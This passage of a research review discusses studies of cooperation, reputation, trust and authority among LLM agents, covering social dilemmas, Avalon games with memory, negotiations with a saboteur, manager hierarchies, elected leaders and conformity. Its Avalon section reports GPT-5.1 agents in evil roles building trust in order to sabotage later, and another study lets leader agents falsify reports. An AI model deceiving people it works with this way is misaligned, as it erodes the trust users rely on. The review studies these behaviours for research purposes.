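| Repeated play | 77 | 33 | 36 | 89 | 59 |
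| Mediation | 83 | 47 | 67 | 81 | 70 |
| Contracts | 84 | 88 | 71 | 78 | 80 |

The paper's most striking comparison is between a rise from 7% to 23% with reputation and 80% with contracts. These figures are averages across all four games and use the extended record. Results varied widely by game. The basic record quadrupled the gains from cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma and increased them even more in the trust game, but did not increase them in the traveler's dilemma.

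In the trust game, the two agents' combined payoff is 20 if the first agent invests and 8 if it does not, however the second agent divides the returns. The 67% result therefore means that agents invested in about two thirds of the games, but it does not show how often their partners shared. Investing is profitable only if the partner shares more than half the time, so the investors may have been right to trust their partners' records, or they may have lost money.

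Unlike a reputation system, a contract can make cooperation an agent's best choice whatever the others do, and the program enforces the payments. A reputation system relies on other agents to reward good conduct and punish bad conduct. The 80% figure is a useful guide for a company that controls the platform where agents meet, but agents without a common authority could not be sure that anyone would pay.

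Tewolde and colleagues prove that all of these mechanisms can support full cooperation among rational agents, although for reputation with the basic record the proof allows threats that agents might not want to carry out. In all four games, agents cooperated less with the extended record than with the basic one, most clearly in the trust game. Given the proof, the extended record should have worked better, because it lets an agent see whether a partner's defection was a justified punishment. Tewolde and colleagues suggest that the additional information, or the way they worded it, made the agents less cooperative.

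The agents also seem to have responded weakly to incentives. In further tests with the Prisoner's Dilemma, reputation worked better when the game was less likely to continue, even though agents then had less reason to protect their records. It also worked better when the record covered fewer rounds.

Agents noticed bad conduct and defected 80 to 100% of the time against partners that had defected in the previous round. But they cooperated less with partners that had just cooperated than with partners that had no history, which suggests that a good record earned no reward. However, this comparison mixes the effect of a good record with the effect of experience. All agents started together, so partners lacked a history only in the first round. By the time an agent met a partner that had just cooperated, it had played at least one round and may have met defectors. Tewolde and colleagues could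 separate the two effects by adding a new agent halfway through a game and comparing how others treated it with how they treated established cooperators.

In the public goods game and the traveler's dilemma, every LLM except the two versions of Gemini defected at least half the time in the first round. The records did not protect the more cooperative agents. With the basic record, each Gemini agent earned 1.01 per round in the public goods game, barely more than the 1 it would have earned if everyone had defected, while Qwen earned 1.22. With the extended record, both Gemini agents earned less than 1.

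Tewolde and colleagues also simulated what would happen if users gradually switched to the LLMs that earned the most. Cooperation rose to between 90 and 100% with repeated play, mediation and contracts. They could not run this simulation for reputation because partners changed at random, which meant they had no separate results for each combination of LLMs. The paper's finding that competition strengthens cooperation therefore does not cover reputation.

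### Why the results differ

Lower cooperativeness in newer models would not explain the difference between ALIGN and CoopEval very well. Almost all the recent LLMs in CoopEval defected without a mechanism, and most of those in ALIGN defected without gossip. ALIGN's agents cooperated once gossip gave them a reason to. The two experiments have no LLM in common, though, so some difference between the models may still contribute. All of these LLMs have more capable successors, and neither experiment shows how those would behave.

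ALIGN's agents had more to gain from a good reputation than CoopEval's. Zhu and colleagues told them to value a payoff in the next round at 99% of one received now, which makes the future worth 99 times the current round. In CoopEval, each round had an 80% chance of leading to another, so the future was worth only four rounds. According to Tewolde and colleagues' calculations, that should have been enough for rational agents to cooperate, and raising the chance of another round from 70% to 90% did not help in their tests. Incentives are therefore unlikely to be the whole explanation, unless LLM agents respond only when the future is worth a great many rounds.

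The mix of LLMs may matter more. RepuNet and ALIGN used copies of a single LLM in each group, whereas CoopEval mixed different LLMs. If the copies all tend to start by helping, they may all cooperate without ever having to judge a defector. A mixed group is likely to include some agents that defect early, and the others then have to decide how to treat both the defectors and the agents that punish them.

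Punishing a defector can quickly spoil honest agents' records. Suppose one agent in a group of six always defects, and the other five defect only when they meet it. Each meets it in one round out of five. The chance that an honest agent's record contains a defection is then 36% for a two-round record, 49% (1 − 0.8³) for three rounds and 59% for four. If agents distrust anyone with a defection on its record, the damage spreads further, and longer records make it worse. This could be why shorter records worked better in CoopEval, although Tewolde and colleagues suggest that LLMs may handle long histories badly.

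The extended record contains the information needed to excuse a justified defection, but an agent has to look back through several games to find it. The agent may still reject the excuse, since the LLMs that Wei and colleagues tested tended to disapprove of justified defections meant as punishment.

Written evaluations may make this easier. An ALIGN agent can read praise for a donor's generosity, while a CoopEval agent sees only neutral tags and has to infer which actions were good. But an agent that repeatedly reads such praise may imitate the generosity without considering whom to trust, so the wording may encourage cooperation even when the information is useless. RepuNet's prompts may have the same effect, because they name trustworthiness and cooperation as the basis of a good reputation.

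RepuNet lets agents choose their partners, so an honest agent can stop meeting a defector instead of punishing it. In ALIGN and CoopEval, the program chose the partners, and agents could protect themselves only by refusing to cooperate. Partner choice therefore cannot explain ALIGN's high cooperation, but it may be an important reason for RepuNet's.

Researchers could test whether the mix of LLMs or the form of the record causes the weak result in CoopEval by running one Prisoner's Dilemma in four versions. The groups would contain either copies of one LLM or several different LLMs, and the record would be either a program's log or gossip from witnesses. The payoffs, the random pairing and the chance of another round would stay the same. If the mix of LLMs is the cause, groups of copies should cooperate even with a log. If the form of the record is the cause, mixed groups should cooperate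 once they have gossip. Low cooperation in all four versions would suggest that the cause is the incentives or the particular models.

That experiment would need another control to show whether agents use the content of the record. The program could secretly swap agents' records while keeping the wording the same. Each group should include a few agents that always defect, since swapping records makes no difference if everyone has a good one. Agents that use the records would then cooperate with defectors who carry good records and refuse honest agents who carry bad ones. If they treated both alike, their cooperation would have to come from the prompt or from a general willingness to help. For RepuNet, the equivalent test would keep the opinions and gossip but assign partners at random.

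Most of this evidence comes from pairwise encounters, even when the population is much larger than three. RepuNet had 20 agents, but each judged and responded to one partner at a time. Agents did the same in ALIGN's donation game and in three of the four games in CoopEval. Punishing a defector is easier in pairs because the punishment doesn't also hurt honest bystanders.

CoopEval's public goods game is the exception, and the basic record there raised the gains from cooperation only from 3% to 17%. The game had just three players, so it does not test larger groups. With three players and a multiplier of 1.5, an agent gets back half of what it contributes. Repeating the game with five and ten players would require multipliers of 2.5 and 5 to keep that return the same, because each member receives a smaller share of the pool. Full cooperation would then be worth more to each agent in the larger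 groups, so if agents still cooperated less, weaker incentives could not be the reason.

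## Reputations formed from memory of earlier encounters

RepuNet, ALIGN and CoopEval all gave agents either a procedure for judging one another or a record to consult. Without either, LLM agents can still remember how others behaved if they keep notes from one game to the next. Those notes work as reputations only if agents act on them, most visibly when choosing whom to work with.

### Fifty games among the same five players

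In *Trust, Lies, and Long Memories*, Suveen Ellawela had GPT-5.1 agents play The Resistance: Avalon, a game of hidden roles. With five players, three are good and two are evil. The evil players know each other, and one good player, Merlin, knows who they are. The game has up to five missions for teams of two or three. A leader proposes each team, and all the players discuss it and vote on it. If a majority approves, each team member secretly chooses success or failure. Good players must choose success, and a single choice of failure makes the mission fail. The evil side wins if three missions fail, and the good side wins if three succeed, unless the evil Assassin then correctly names Merlin.

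After each game, the program revealed everyone's role. Each agent then assessed its own play and wrote a short observation about every other player. In later games it read its last three self-assessments and its accumulated observations. The prompts contained no request for scores and no instruction for leaders to choose teams by past conduct.

Ellawela ran 188 games. In the longest series, five agents named Alice, Bob, Charlie, Diana and Eve played 50 games in a row. Another 120 games, half of them without memory, had five to ten players. The last 18 varied how long GPT-5.1 reasoned before answering.

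The agents used their notes. A keyword search of the discussions in the 50-game series found 105 references to earlier games. In the third game, Bob already wanted to start with Alice and Diana because both tended to play straightforwardly early on.

The evidence that each player acquired a distinct and lasting reputation is weaker. The other players called Charlie "subtle" 38 times and Diana 35 times, although Ellawela describes Charlie's count as significantly higher than anyone else's. Descriptions also depended heavily on roles. Alice was called "straightforward" 28 times after playing a good role and once after playing an evil one, and for Bob the counts were 27 and 0. The agents wrote these descriptions after learning the roles, and an agent that has just learned Bob was evil is unlikely to call him straightforward, whatever he did. The counts are therefore weak evidence for Ellawela's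 suggestion that agents learned how each player behaves in each role. Descriptions written before the reveal would be a fairer test.

To see whether reputation affected the choice of teams, Ellawela counted positive words such as "trustworthy" and "reliable" in the notes from the first 20 games. Alice received 76, Diana 63, Charlie 49, Bob 42 and Eve 29. In games 21 to 50, Alice and Diana together had 150 places on approved teams, 45.6% more than the 103 for Bob and Eve. Leaders can choose themselves, but the difference was still 38% without those choices.

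### Did reputation cause the choices?

Luck with roles in the later games is unlikely to explain the 47 extra places. Leaders may prefer good players, and Alice and Diana may have played good roles more often, but random assignment over 30 games would typically leave the two pairs only about six good roles apart. Each of those six roles would have to add almost eight places, and a player can join at most five missions in a game.

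A lasting preference for certain names or positions is harder to rule out. The names never changed, and the prompt gave each leader a list of available players. If GPT-5.1 favored Alice and Diana for reasons unrelated to their conduct, it might both praise and choose them more. Bob's preference for the same pair after only two games could reflect either such a bias or a quickly formed reputation.

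Other experiments suggest that these biases are usually small. In 14,000 games of a simplified version of Mafia, *Deceive, Detect, and Disclose* (2025) found that win rates ranged only from 53.8% for players named Diana to 56.0% for players named Bob. In Avalon, by contrast, Diana was more popular than Bob. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) found that most LLMs had little preference for options in particular positions when the order was random. Still, a small bias could grow in repeated games, because an agent that leaders choose early has more chances to join a successful mission and earn praise, which gives leaders a reason to choose it again.

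The comparison also covers only four players with one shared history. The 30 later games are not independent tests, because the same notes influenced all of them. If some players were more popular for some lasting reason other than reputation, the better-regarded pair would still be the more popular pair half the time. The ten five-player games without memory offer a first check. If leaders favored Alice and Diana in those games too, their popularity could be explained without memory.

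A swapped-history experiment would be more conclusive. The experimenter would save all the agents' memories after game 20, then swap the other agents' notes about Alice with their notes about Eve. Alice and Eve would keep their own self-assessments, so only the others' opinions of them would change. The agents would then play games 21 to 50 twice with the same sequence of roles, once with the original notes and once with the swapped ones. If the extra team places moved to Eve, the notes would be the cause. If they stayed with Alice, her name, position or own conduct would be a better explanation. Repeating this from many 20-game histories would show whether the result depends on one unusual series.

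### Earning trust in order to betray it

An evil player can build trust within a game by letting early missions succeed, then sabotage later ones. In the series that varied reasoning effort, evil players did this in none of six games at low effort, five of six at medium effort and four of six at high effort.

Ellawela compares this with a rate of 36% (27 of 76) in other five-player games at low effort. But the other series contain only 70 such games, so the 76 probably include the six in which no evil player used the strategy. Without those six, the rate is 39%. At that rate, the strategy would be absent from all six games by chance about one time in 20, so the contrast between 0 and 75% probably exaggerates the effect of reasoning.

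The difference between 39% and 75% may be real, but the 12 games are not independent, since the agents had memory and may have repeated a strategy because they remembered it working. The discussion prompt also told evil players to deceive others "while appearing trustworthy".

Some players warned against relying on earlier games. In game 35, Bob said that judging by them could be a trap if a trusted player was evil this time. Eve wanted to avoid "trusted" pairs and suggested Bob and Charlie. The advice was sound because the program assigned roles at random, so a player's previous roles were no guide to its current one. Past games could help only by showing habits that differed between good and evil play.

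Bob and Eve had also received the least praise in the first 20 games, so they had the most to gain if leaders ignored earlier games. Ellawela reports that such warnings eventually became standard practice. If the warnings also changed behavior, the gap in team places should be smaller after game 35 than before it.

### Experiments that control the history

In *Trust Between AI Agents*, Yujiao Chen (2026) controlled one agent's past conduct by scripting when it made mistakes. Its three teammates ran on the LLM under test. Each of the four agents solved an arithmetic puzzle, and the team escaped if one of them submitted all four answers correctly. A wrong submission killed the agent that made it. Before submitting, agents could pay a coin to check a teammate's puzzle. Chen compared agents that kept a summary of earlier games with agents that started each game afresh.

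When the scripted agent was always right, GPT-5.1 agents with memory made 0.42 checks per game, and those without memory made 2.80. Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro reduced their checks by 58 to 76%, while two smaller models changed much less. These totals include checks on every teammate, so some of the drop may come from agents learning that games usually went well.

The response to a mistake is better evidence of a personal reputation. When the scripted agent made one mistake, in the first game, GPT-5.1 agents aimed 47.5% of their checks in later games at its puzzle, compared with 14.3% when it made none. The two Claude models instead checked the whole team more. GPT-5.1, the model in the Avalon study, can therefore respond to a remembered failure by checking that particular teammate more. But agents in this game could not choose their teammates, so the experiment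 does not show whether they would have excluded the one that failed.

Smaller models may ignore peers' past accuracy even when it is informative. Zhou, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Context Learning*, trained two 3-billion-parameter models to answer questions after reading two peers' answers. On five earlier questions, one peer had always been right and the other always wrong. The researchers then reversed which peer was right on the new question. A model that relied on the peers' records should have done much worse, but when the peers showed their reasoning, accuracy never fell by more than 5.4 percentage points. The models seem to have relied on the peers' reasoning and largely ignored their records.

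Zhou and colleagues got better results by making models describe each peer's reliability before seeing the new question. On programming questions where the peers gave only answers, this raised an untrained Qwen model's accuracy from 50.0% to 75.7%.

Chu, Joseph and colleagues (2026), in *Peer Memory Changes Who LLM Agents Consult Without a Detected Gain*, tested how records of earlier encounters affect partner choice. Six agents answered questions that required information from two passages. Each agent had one passage, and only two of the six passages were useful. In each of three rounds, an agent read one peer's answer and revised its own. A program chose the peer, using statistics on how well the agent had done after reading each peer's earlier answers. After 40 questions, the researchers kept these statistics, erased them or assigned them to the wrong peers.

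Keeping the statistics raised the share of choices that went to another agent with a useful passage by 4.9 percentage points with Qwen3-32B and 4.1 with Gemma 4 31B. Accuracy did not detectably improve with either model. Qwen also chose better with the correct statistics than with the shuffled ones, but the difference was uncertain for Gemma.

A program made these choices, so they do not show how an LLM would use the same history. In an earlier test, Chu and colleagues let the LLMs choose peers using similar statistics. Gemma agents almost always returned to the same peer, and Qwen agents answered slightly less accurately than when they chose peers at random.

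### Accurate trust without agreement

An agent that knows whom to distrust may still not know how to respond. In *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough*, Sarker, Choudhury and colleagues (2026) had five parties negotiate projects such as a permit program for freight hubs. Each deal settled five issues with four options each, so there were 1,024 possible deals. Each party had private scores for the options and a threshold, which was its payoff if the negotiation failed.

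The parties took turns proposing deals for up to 15 rounds. A deal passed if at least four of the five parties accepted it, including the proposer. One party secretly wanted the negotiation to fail, but every game had at least seven deals that met the thresholds of the other four. The same parties played 20 games in a row, and the researchers repeated this ten times for each version.

Agents did not carry transcripts from game to game. They carried only private trust scores between 0 and 1, one for each other party, which started at 0.5. Sarker and colleagues tested three ways of updating them. In the beta reputation system, the LLM counted each party's positive acts, such as keeping a commitment, and its negative acts, such as reversing a vote without explanation. A program then calculated

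trust = (p + 1)/(p + n + 2).

For the first game, p is the share of the counted acts that were positive, and n is the share that were negative. A party with three positive acts and one negative act has p = 0.75 and n = 0.25, which gives a trust score of 1.75/3 = 0.58. After each later game, the program reduces the old p and n by 10% and adds the new shares.

In the second method, the LLM scored each party on five measures of obstruction, such as how often its vote was decisive in defeating a deal. In the third, free-form method, the LLM chose its own criteria. Under both methods, the new score was 70% of the old one plus 30% of the latest judgment.

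Sarker and colleagues focused on Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 4.1 Fast because two other reasoning models already reached agreement in about 95% of games without trust scores, which left little room for improvement. In the main setting, agents gave the saboteur the lowest trust score in 82.5% to 100% of assessments by the fifth game, compared with 25% expected by chance.

Under the free-form method, an obstructive party could also earn a good reputation. Agents based most of their judgments on consistency and willingness to compromise, and gave obstruction at most 3.3% of the weight. Some saw the saboteur's constant rejections as a sign of reliability. When Grok had no advice on using the scores, its average trust in the saboteur rose to 0.62, although its trust in honest parties rose further.

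The table gives the percentage of games that ended in agreement. The last two rows are for the free-form method. A hard bargainer is an honest party instructed to reject, by default, any deal that barely clears its threshold.

| Trust scores and advice | Gemini, two hard bargainers | Gemini, one | Grok, two hard bargainers | Grok, one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No scores | 47.0 | 36.5 | 41.5 | 45.5 |
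| All scores fixed at 0.5, with advice | 41.5 | 31.0 | 36.5 | 49.0 |
| Random scores, with advice | 46.5 | 33.5 | 46.5 | 55.5 |
| Agents' own scores, no advice | 47.0 | 48.5 | 46.5 | 45.0 |
| Agents' own scores, with advice | 47.0 | 52.5 | 53.5 | 68.5 |

Trust scores without advice produced no statistically significant increase in agreement under any of the three methods. Free-form scores with advice raised Grok's agreement rate by 12 percentage points when there were two hard bargainers and by 23 when there was one. With one hard bargainer, random scores with the same advice raised the rate by 10 points, but that increase was not statistically significant.

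Better advice seems to have mattered more than better trust. Sarker and colleagues gave the scores that Grok agents had formed without advice to agents that did receive advice. With one hard bargainer, agreement rose by 16.5 to 30.5 points, depending on the method. With two, it rose by only 3.5 to 8 points, which was not significant.

Accurate trust was not enough because of the voting rule. A deal could survive only one rejection, which usually came from the saboteur, so a second from any honest party would defeat it. In about 90% of Gemini's failed games with trust scores and two hard bargainers, at least one deal that suited all four honest parties failed because a hard bargainer and the saboteur both rejected it. The hard bargainer had usually identified the saboteur, but it recognized in only 0.8% of cases that its own vote was therefore decisive.

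The advice included much of this reasoning. Proposers read that an unreliable party's vote might already be lost, using up the only rejection a deal could survive, and voters read that settling with parties they trusted might leave them better off than waiting. Grok's improvement therefore shows that it could follow the argument once it had read it. The hard bargainers' instructions to hold out also explain some of the failures, so agents with more flexible instructions might make better use of what they know.

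Trust affected whom agents tried to work with. Without scores, agents designed at most 13% of proposals to pass without the least trusted party's vote. That share rose to between 19 and 37% with scores, and to between 41 and 52% with both scores and advice. When a deal met a voter's threshold, the acceptance rate was also 9 to 40 percentage points higher if the voter trusted the proposer than if it distrusted the proposer.

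The difference in acceptance does not prove that trust scores influenced the votes, because the distrusted proposer was usually the saboteur, whose deals may have been worse in other ways. The games with random scores allow a better test because those scores did not depend on anyone's conduct. If voters in those games accepted more deals from proposers with high scores, an unearned good reputation would be enough to win support.

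## Authority assigned to an agent

An agent can also sway a group because its designer gave it authority, but authority, status, network position and influence can each belong to a different agent. Suppose five agents write a market report. A has authority because the designer lets it reject drafts, but it has no influence because the writer, E, returns rejected drafts to it unchanged. B has status because the others all name it as the most competent. C has a central network position because every message to E passes through it, though C forwards the messages unaltered. D only speaks first, but it has influence because the report reaches a different conclusion when an experimenter replaces its opening message.

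A researcher can tell who has authority from the designer's rules, who is central from the message log, and who has status by asking the agents. To tell who has influence, the researcher must run an experiment that changes one agent's message or powers.

### A manager who can send work back

*Loop-Back Authority in LLM Agent Teams* (Agachan, van Duijn and Zohrehvand, 2026) compares teams whose managers had different powers. Each team had a Researcher, an Analyst, a Writer, a Critic and a Manager, and wrote business reports on 43 gaming laptops using specifications and customer reviews from Amazon. A flat team and a hierarchical team each wrote one report per laptop. The flat team's Manager could only comment, while the hierarchical team's Manager could reject any agent's work and make that agent revise it, up to twice per report. The experimenters assigned roles at random to five recent models,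 including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and gave both teams the same model in each role.

The same five models each judged every report, scoring it from 1 to 5 on clarity (structure, coherence and conciseness) and on utility (practical advice, analysis of causes and strategic depth). A program checked the technical specifications in each report against the product listing.

The flat teams scored about 0.09 points higher on both utility and clarity, with an average utility of 4.72 against 4.62. The effect size (the average difference divided by the standard deviation of the differences) was 0.42 for utility (p = 0.009) and 0.34 for clarity (p = 0.030). The clarity result is fragile, because leaving out any one of three judges makes it statistically insignificant. Accuracy did not differ, and 85 of the 86 reports restated every listed specification correctly under an improved version of the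 specification check. The hierarchical teams used 51.5% more tokens, the units of text that models read and write.

The gap appeared when Writers revised their work. The hierarchical teams' first drafts were statistically indistinguishable from the flat teams' reports. Second drafts kept most of the text but had about two more hedging words, such as "may" and "could", per 1,000 words. One Writer returned a draft unchanged, like E in the market-report example. In 11 of the 43 hierarchical runs, the Manager never sent anything back. Those reports scored slightly higher than the flat teams' reports on the same laptops, though 11 pairs are too few to rule out chance.

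Agachan and colleagues conclude that a manager's authority improves quality when the manager can verify the work and lowers it when the manager can only give opinions. They did not test the first claim, because nearly every report already had the specifications right and a Manager had almost nothing to correct. The drop in quality may come from revision rather than authority. Flat teams stopped after the Critic's review, so the experiment compared their first drafts with drafts from managed teams that had usually been revised. Adding a third kind of team, whose Writer revises once after reading the Critic's comments but may ignore them, would test whether the hedging comes from orders or from revision.

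The Managers differed in more than their authority, although the paper describes the teams as differing in exactly one link. The Manager that could reject work read the team's entire record after every step, followed a guide for deciding what to send back, and could choose when to end the run. The other Manager read only the latest piece of work.

The hedging may not have made the reports worse. The experimenters had collected about ten reviews per laptop, so some caution may have been justified. Two people who compared 20 pairs of reports without knowing which team wrote them chose the flat team's report in 21 of 39 cases, close to an even split. The judges' preference for firmer claims could be a tendency that these models share.

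Earlier comparisons disagree about whether hierarchical or flat teams do better. According to Agachan and colleagues' review, Muralidharan and colleagues found that flat teams did better on four tests of commonsense and social reasoning. In the study of OrgAgent, a system with separate layers for governance, execution and compliance, hierarchical teams did better on reading comprehension and multi-step questions. Zhang and colleagues found that the better structure depends on the agents' traits. Agachan and colleagues suggest that hierarchy helps when a manager can easily check an answer. But they say that earlier comparisons used short, verifiable answers, so ease of checking does not clearly distinguish the studies that favored hierarchy from those that favored flat teams. Earlier studies also changed entire systems at once, so differences in prompts, roles or tools could explain the conflicting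 results.

### Leaders with and without elections

A leader can change what a group does even if nobody has to obey the leader's orders. Faulkner, Deshpande and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership*, tested this with groups of eight agents that shared a renewable stock of up to 100 units. Each agent gained by taking more, but the group lost everything if the stock ran out. Their system, AgentElect, ran for up to six cycles.

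In each cycle, four candidates each wrote an agenda for managing the stock, and the other four agents elected the one with the most votes. All eight agents knew the winner's agenda and privately decided how much to harvest. Only the winner then saw how much each agent had taken. It wrote a report, which it could falsify, and opened a discussion. The remaining stock grew by a random factor between 1 and 3, up to the limit of 100. The simulation ended early if the stock fell below a minimum, such as 5 units.

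Eight agents can each take 6.25 units from a full stock of 100, and with an average growth factor of 2, the remaining 50 units grow back to 100. Voters had neutral personas. Candidates were altruistic, prosocial, individualistic or competitive, depending on how much they valued the group's gains relative to their own. Some other groups held no elections, and one agent with such a persona led every cycle. The rest had no leader, and every agent was neutral.

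Across 640 simulations with GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, including some with 20 agents, groups with elected leaders harvested 55.4% more in total than leaderless groups and survived 128.6% longer. Compared with fixed leaders, the gains were 16.7% and 35.5%. The table gives the results for eight GPT-4o agents instructed to be truthful:

| Leadership | Total harvest | Cycles survived | Groups surviving all six cycles (%) |
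|---|---|---|---|
| None | 118 | 1.9 | 0 |
| Elected, average | 179 | 4.5 | 63 |
| Fixed, average | 167 | 3.8 | 53 |
| Fixed, prosocial | 221 | 5.8 | 90 |
| Fixed, altruistic | 182 | 5.2 | 80 |
| Fixed, individualistic | 165 | 3.2 | 40 |
| Fixed, competitive | 101 | 1.1 | 0 |

Groups that elected their leader did better than the average group with an appointed leader, but competitive leaders make up a quarter of that average, and their groups collapsed almost at once. Groups with a fixed prosocial leader did better than those that held elections. Voting is useful here for avoiding a bad leader when nobody knows in advance which candidates are good. The agents mostly elected prosocial and altruistic candidates and often gave competitive ones no votes.

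Elected groups also differed in membership, since four of their eight agents had candidate personas and harvested whether or not they won. Prosocial and altruistic agents typically took less than 6.25 units each, while groups of only neutral agents exhausted the stock within two cycles on average. Replacing neutral agents with restrained ones could therefore help a group survive longer even if nobody followed the winner. Choosing the winner by lottery from the same four candidates would show how much the vote itself adds.

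Membership is a much weaker explanation for the success of a fixed prosocial leader, because only one agent in the group had a special persona. One agent's restraint could hardly triple the group's survival time unless the others also took less. The cause may still be the leader's agenda rather than its authority, since leaderless groups had no common agenda. Giving a leaderless group the same agenda, without attributing it to any agent, would test this.

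The pattern was similar in groups of 20 GPT-4.1 agents. Every leaderless group collapsed in the first cycle. Groups with elected leaders lasted 5.6 cycles on average, and those with fixed leaders lasted 3.4. But groups with a fixed prosocial leader again did better than the elected average, and all of them survived all six cycles.

Faulkner and colleagues also measured network position by counting how often agents mentioned one another or nominated one another to speak next. An agent's degree centrality is the number of mentions and nominations it receives. Its betweenness centrality measures how often it lies on the shortest path between two other agents, counting agents in more frequent contact as closer together. Its importance centrality is higher if the agents that mention it are important.

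Candidates that lost elections remained prominent in the discussion. In groups with one candidate of each type, prosocial candidates had a degree centrality of 82.6 and competitive candidates 63.4, a difference that was not statistically significant. In groups with more self-interested candidates, individualists had a higher importance centrality than prosocial candidates despite losing to them. Faulkner and colleagues call such agents "influential outsiders", but a mention is not evidence of influence. Agents may have mentioned a competitive candidate because it had taken far more than its share. An experimenter could measure its influence by removing its messages from the discussion and checking whether the others' next harvests changed.

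### Authority behind a norm or an answer

Two studies of deference appear to disagree about whether LLM agents respond to authority. *Everyone Conforms, No One Believes* (YS, 2026) placed 20 agents in discussions of a policy that 16 of them privately opposed, such as a return to the office. The support behind the policy ranged from a casual remark by a few peers (level 1) to an order from the highest authority (level 5). Averaged over eight models, between 80 and 88% of opponents conformed in public at every level. The rate was highest at level 1, where authority was weakest.

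Qu, Fu and Hu (2026), in *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct*, gave models 2,500 multiple-choice questions. A model first answered alone, then saw the answers of six simulated peers, some with titles such as "team leader" or "research director", and answered again. As the number of titled peers rose from one to five, models switched more often to the answer those peers endorsed. The increase was about 30 percentage points when that answer was right and 28 when it was wrong.

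That increase overstates the effect of titles. The titled peers all gave one answer and the rest all gave another, so going from one title to five also raised the number of peers supporting the endorsed answer from one to five out of six. The majority force that De Marzo and colleagues measured could produce much of the increase even without titles. Qu and colleagues made a fairer comparison in another part of the study, where they added a title to one peer without changing anyone's answer. When the peers disagreed, the title raised the share of correct answers that models abandoned from 15.6% to 20.6%. When all six peers agreed on a wrong answer, the share rose only from 62.9% to 65.0%.

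The two studies therefore agree more than they first appear to. Authority adds little when the group already seems to agree, as in YS's discussions and Qu and colleagues' unanimous groups. It matters somewhat more when peers disagree and the model has to judge who is likely to be right. A research director may know more than the other peers, so the title is a weak reason to prefer the director's answer. In YS's discussions, an opponent already has a view of the policy and only has to decide whether to express it. An opponent who wants to avoid friction has a reason to stay quiet whether the policy comes from a chief executive or from friends.

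The prompts also gave YS's agents that motive directly, by telling opponents to share their thoughts while fitting in. Conformity fell when both this goal and the statement that others seemed supportive were removed, but it still ranged from 52 to 92% across the eight models. Some of the remaining conformity comes from how it was defined, because neutral statements counted as conforming. An agent that listed practical questions and used none of the scorer's keywords for opposition would have been recorded as hiding its views.

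Authority may still affect norm-following. Each level of authority had its own 20 scenarios, so the comparison mixes differences in authority with differences in topic. The instructions for generating most of the scenarios also required the authority behind each policy to make dissent carry social penalties, so even the weakest level was probably fairly strong. A pooled test found a significant difference between levels (p = 0.005), but the difference was not significant in six of the eight models when tested individually. A better test would keep each policy the same and change only the sentence about who supports it, ideally without the instruction to fit in.

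### Titles and ability in pairs

An agent's title may also conflict with its ability. *Status Hierarchies in Language Models* (Barkett, 2026) tested this conflict in 2,989 trials, but each involved only two agents. Both agents read a film review and rated its sentiment from 0 to 1. They then learned about each other's position, saw both ratings and could revise their own. An agent counted as deferring if it moved its rating more than 0.01 toward its partner's.

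Some pairs were two copies of GPT-4.1 nano, and others combined GPT-4.1 nano with the weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo. In some pairs, one agent was a "senior expert and team leader" and the other a "junior trainee".

| Pair and roles | First agent deferred (%) | Second agent deferred (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Two copies, first is senior | 24.1 | 59.2 |
| Two copies, equal roles | 42.5 | 44.1 |
| Stronger and weaker model, stronger is senior | 37.1 | 77.6 |
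| Stronger and weaker model, weaker is senior | 77.1 | 74.1 |
| Stronger and weaker model, equal roles | 75.7 | 77.9 |
| Stronger and weaker model, no roles given | 75.8 | 75.4 |

The roles created a gap of 35 percentage points between identical models. In a pilot that described only the agents' credentials and expertise, the gap was 6 points and not statistically significant. The main experiment's prompts also specified whose judgment should take precedence. By the definitions used here, the pilot tested status, while the main experiment tested authority. Barkett similarly concludes that models respond more to instructions about hierarchy than to signs of social standing.

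Barkett also concludes that differences in capability outweigh assigned status. The evidence is that GPT-3.5 Turbo deferred in 77.9% of trials when paired with GPT-4.1 nano in equal roles, compared with 44.1% for the second of two GPT-4.1 nano agents. But the stronger model deferred almost as often as the weaker one in those mixed pairs, so they showed little sign of a hierarchy. A simpler explanation is that copies of one model may have had fewer chances to defer, because an agent can defer only if the two ratings differ, and copies are more likely to give the same rating. Counting only trials with an initial disagreement would test this.

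Giving the senior role to the weaker model had almost no effect. Barkett suggests that the agents implicitly sensed their relative abilities and that the roles could not override this. But the agents saw only each other's ratings and assigned descriptions, so they probably could not have told which model was stronger. GPT-3.5 Turbo may simply have ignored instructions that GPT-4.1 nano followed. Pairing two copies of GPT-3.5 Turbo as senior and junior would show whether it responds to roles at all.

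Even a clear result from these pairs would not show what happens in a larger group. In a group of five, a junior agent that doubts its superior's opinion may find that the other three agents doubt it too. Whether they can overrule the superior depends on how the group combines their opinions.

### How a hub spreads its own errors

An agent at the center of a network can decide for the group even when most of the others are right. *Conformity Dynamics in LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (Han, Tan and colleagues, 2026) studied this with groups of seven agents that judged whether claims from a fact-checking website were true. In a star network, six agents reported to a hub, whose answer became the group's answer. In a tiered network, four agents reported to two intermediate agents, who reported to the one at the top.

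Each agent i gave a judgment y, where 0 means that the claim is true and 1 that it is false, and a confidence p between 0 and 1. A program then combined i's judgment with those of its neighbors j:

sᵢ = [α pᵢ yᵢ + (1 − α) Σⱼ pⱼ yⱼ] / [α pᵢ + (1 − α) Σⱼ pⱼ]

The new judgment is "false" if s is at least 0.5 and "true" otherwise. The formula uses only the neighbors' judgments when the self-weight α is 0, and only the agent's own when α is 1. The published version adds a tiny constant to the denominator to prevent division by zero.

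Suppose that a claim is false, but the hub calls it true with a confidence of 0.9. Five of the other agents correctly call it false and one calls it true, all with a confidence of 0.6. With α = 0.75, the hub's own judgment has a weight of 0.75 × 0.9 = 0.675, and each of the others has a weight of 0.25 × 0.6 = 0.15. The result is

s = (5 × 0.15) / (0.675 + 6 × 0.15) = 0.75 / 1.575 = 0.48.

The group answers "true", although five of its seven members still believe the correct answer. This happens because the rules make the hub's wrong answer the official one. The hub's confidence also matters. If it were 0.8 instead of 0.9, s would be exactly 0.5 and the group would answer correctly. The models report their own confidence, so an overconfident hub is hard to correct.

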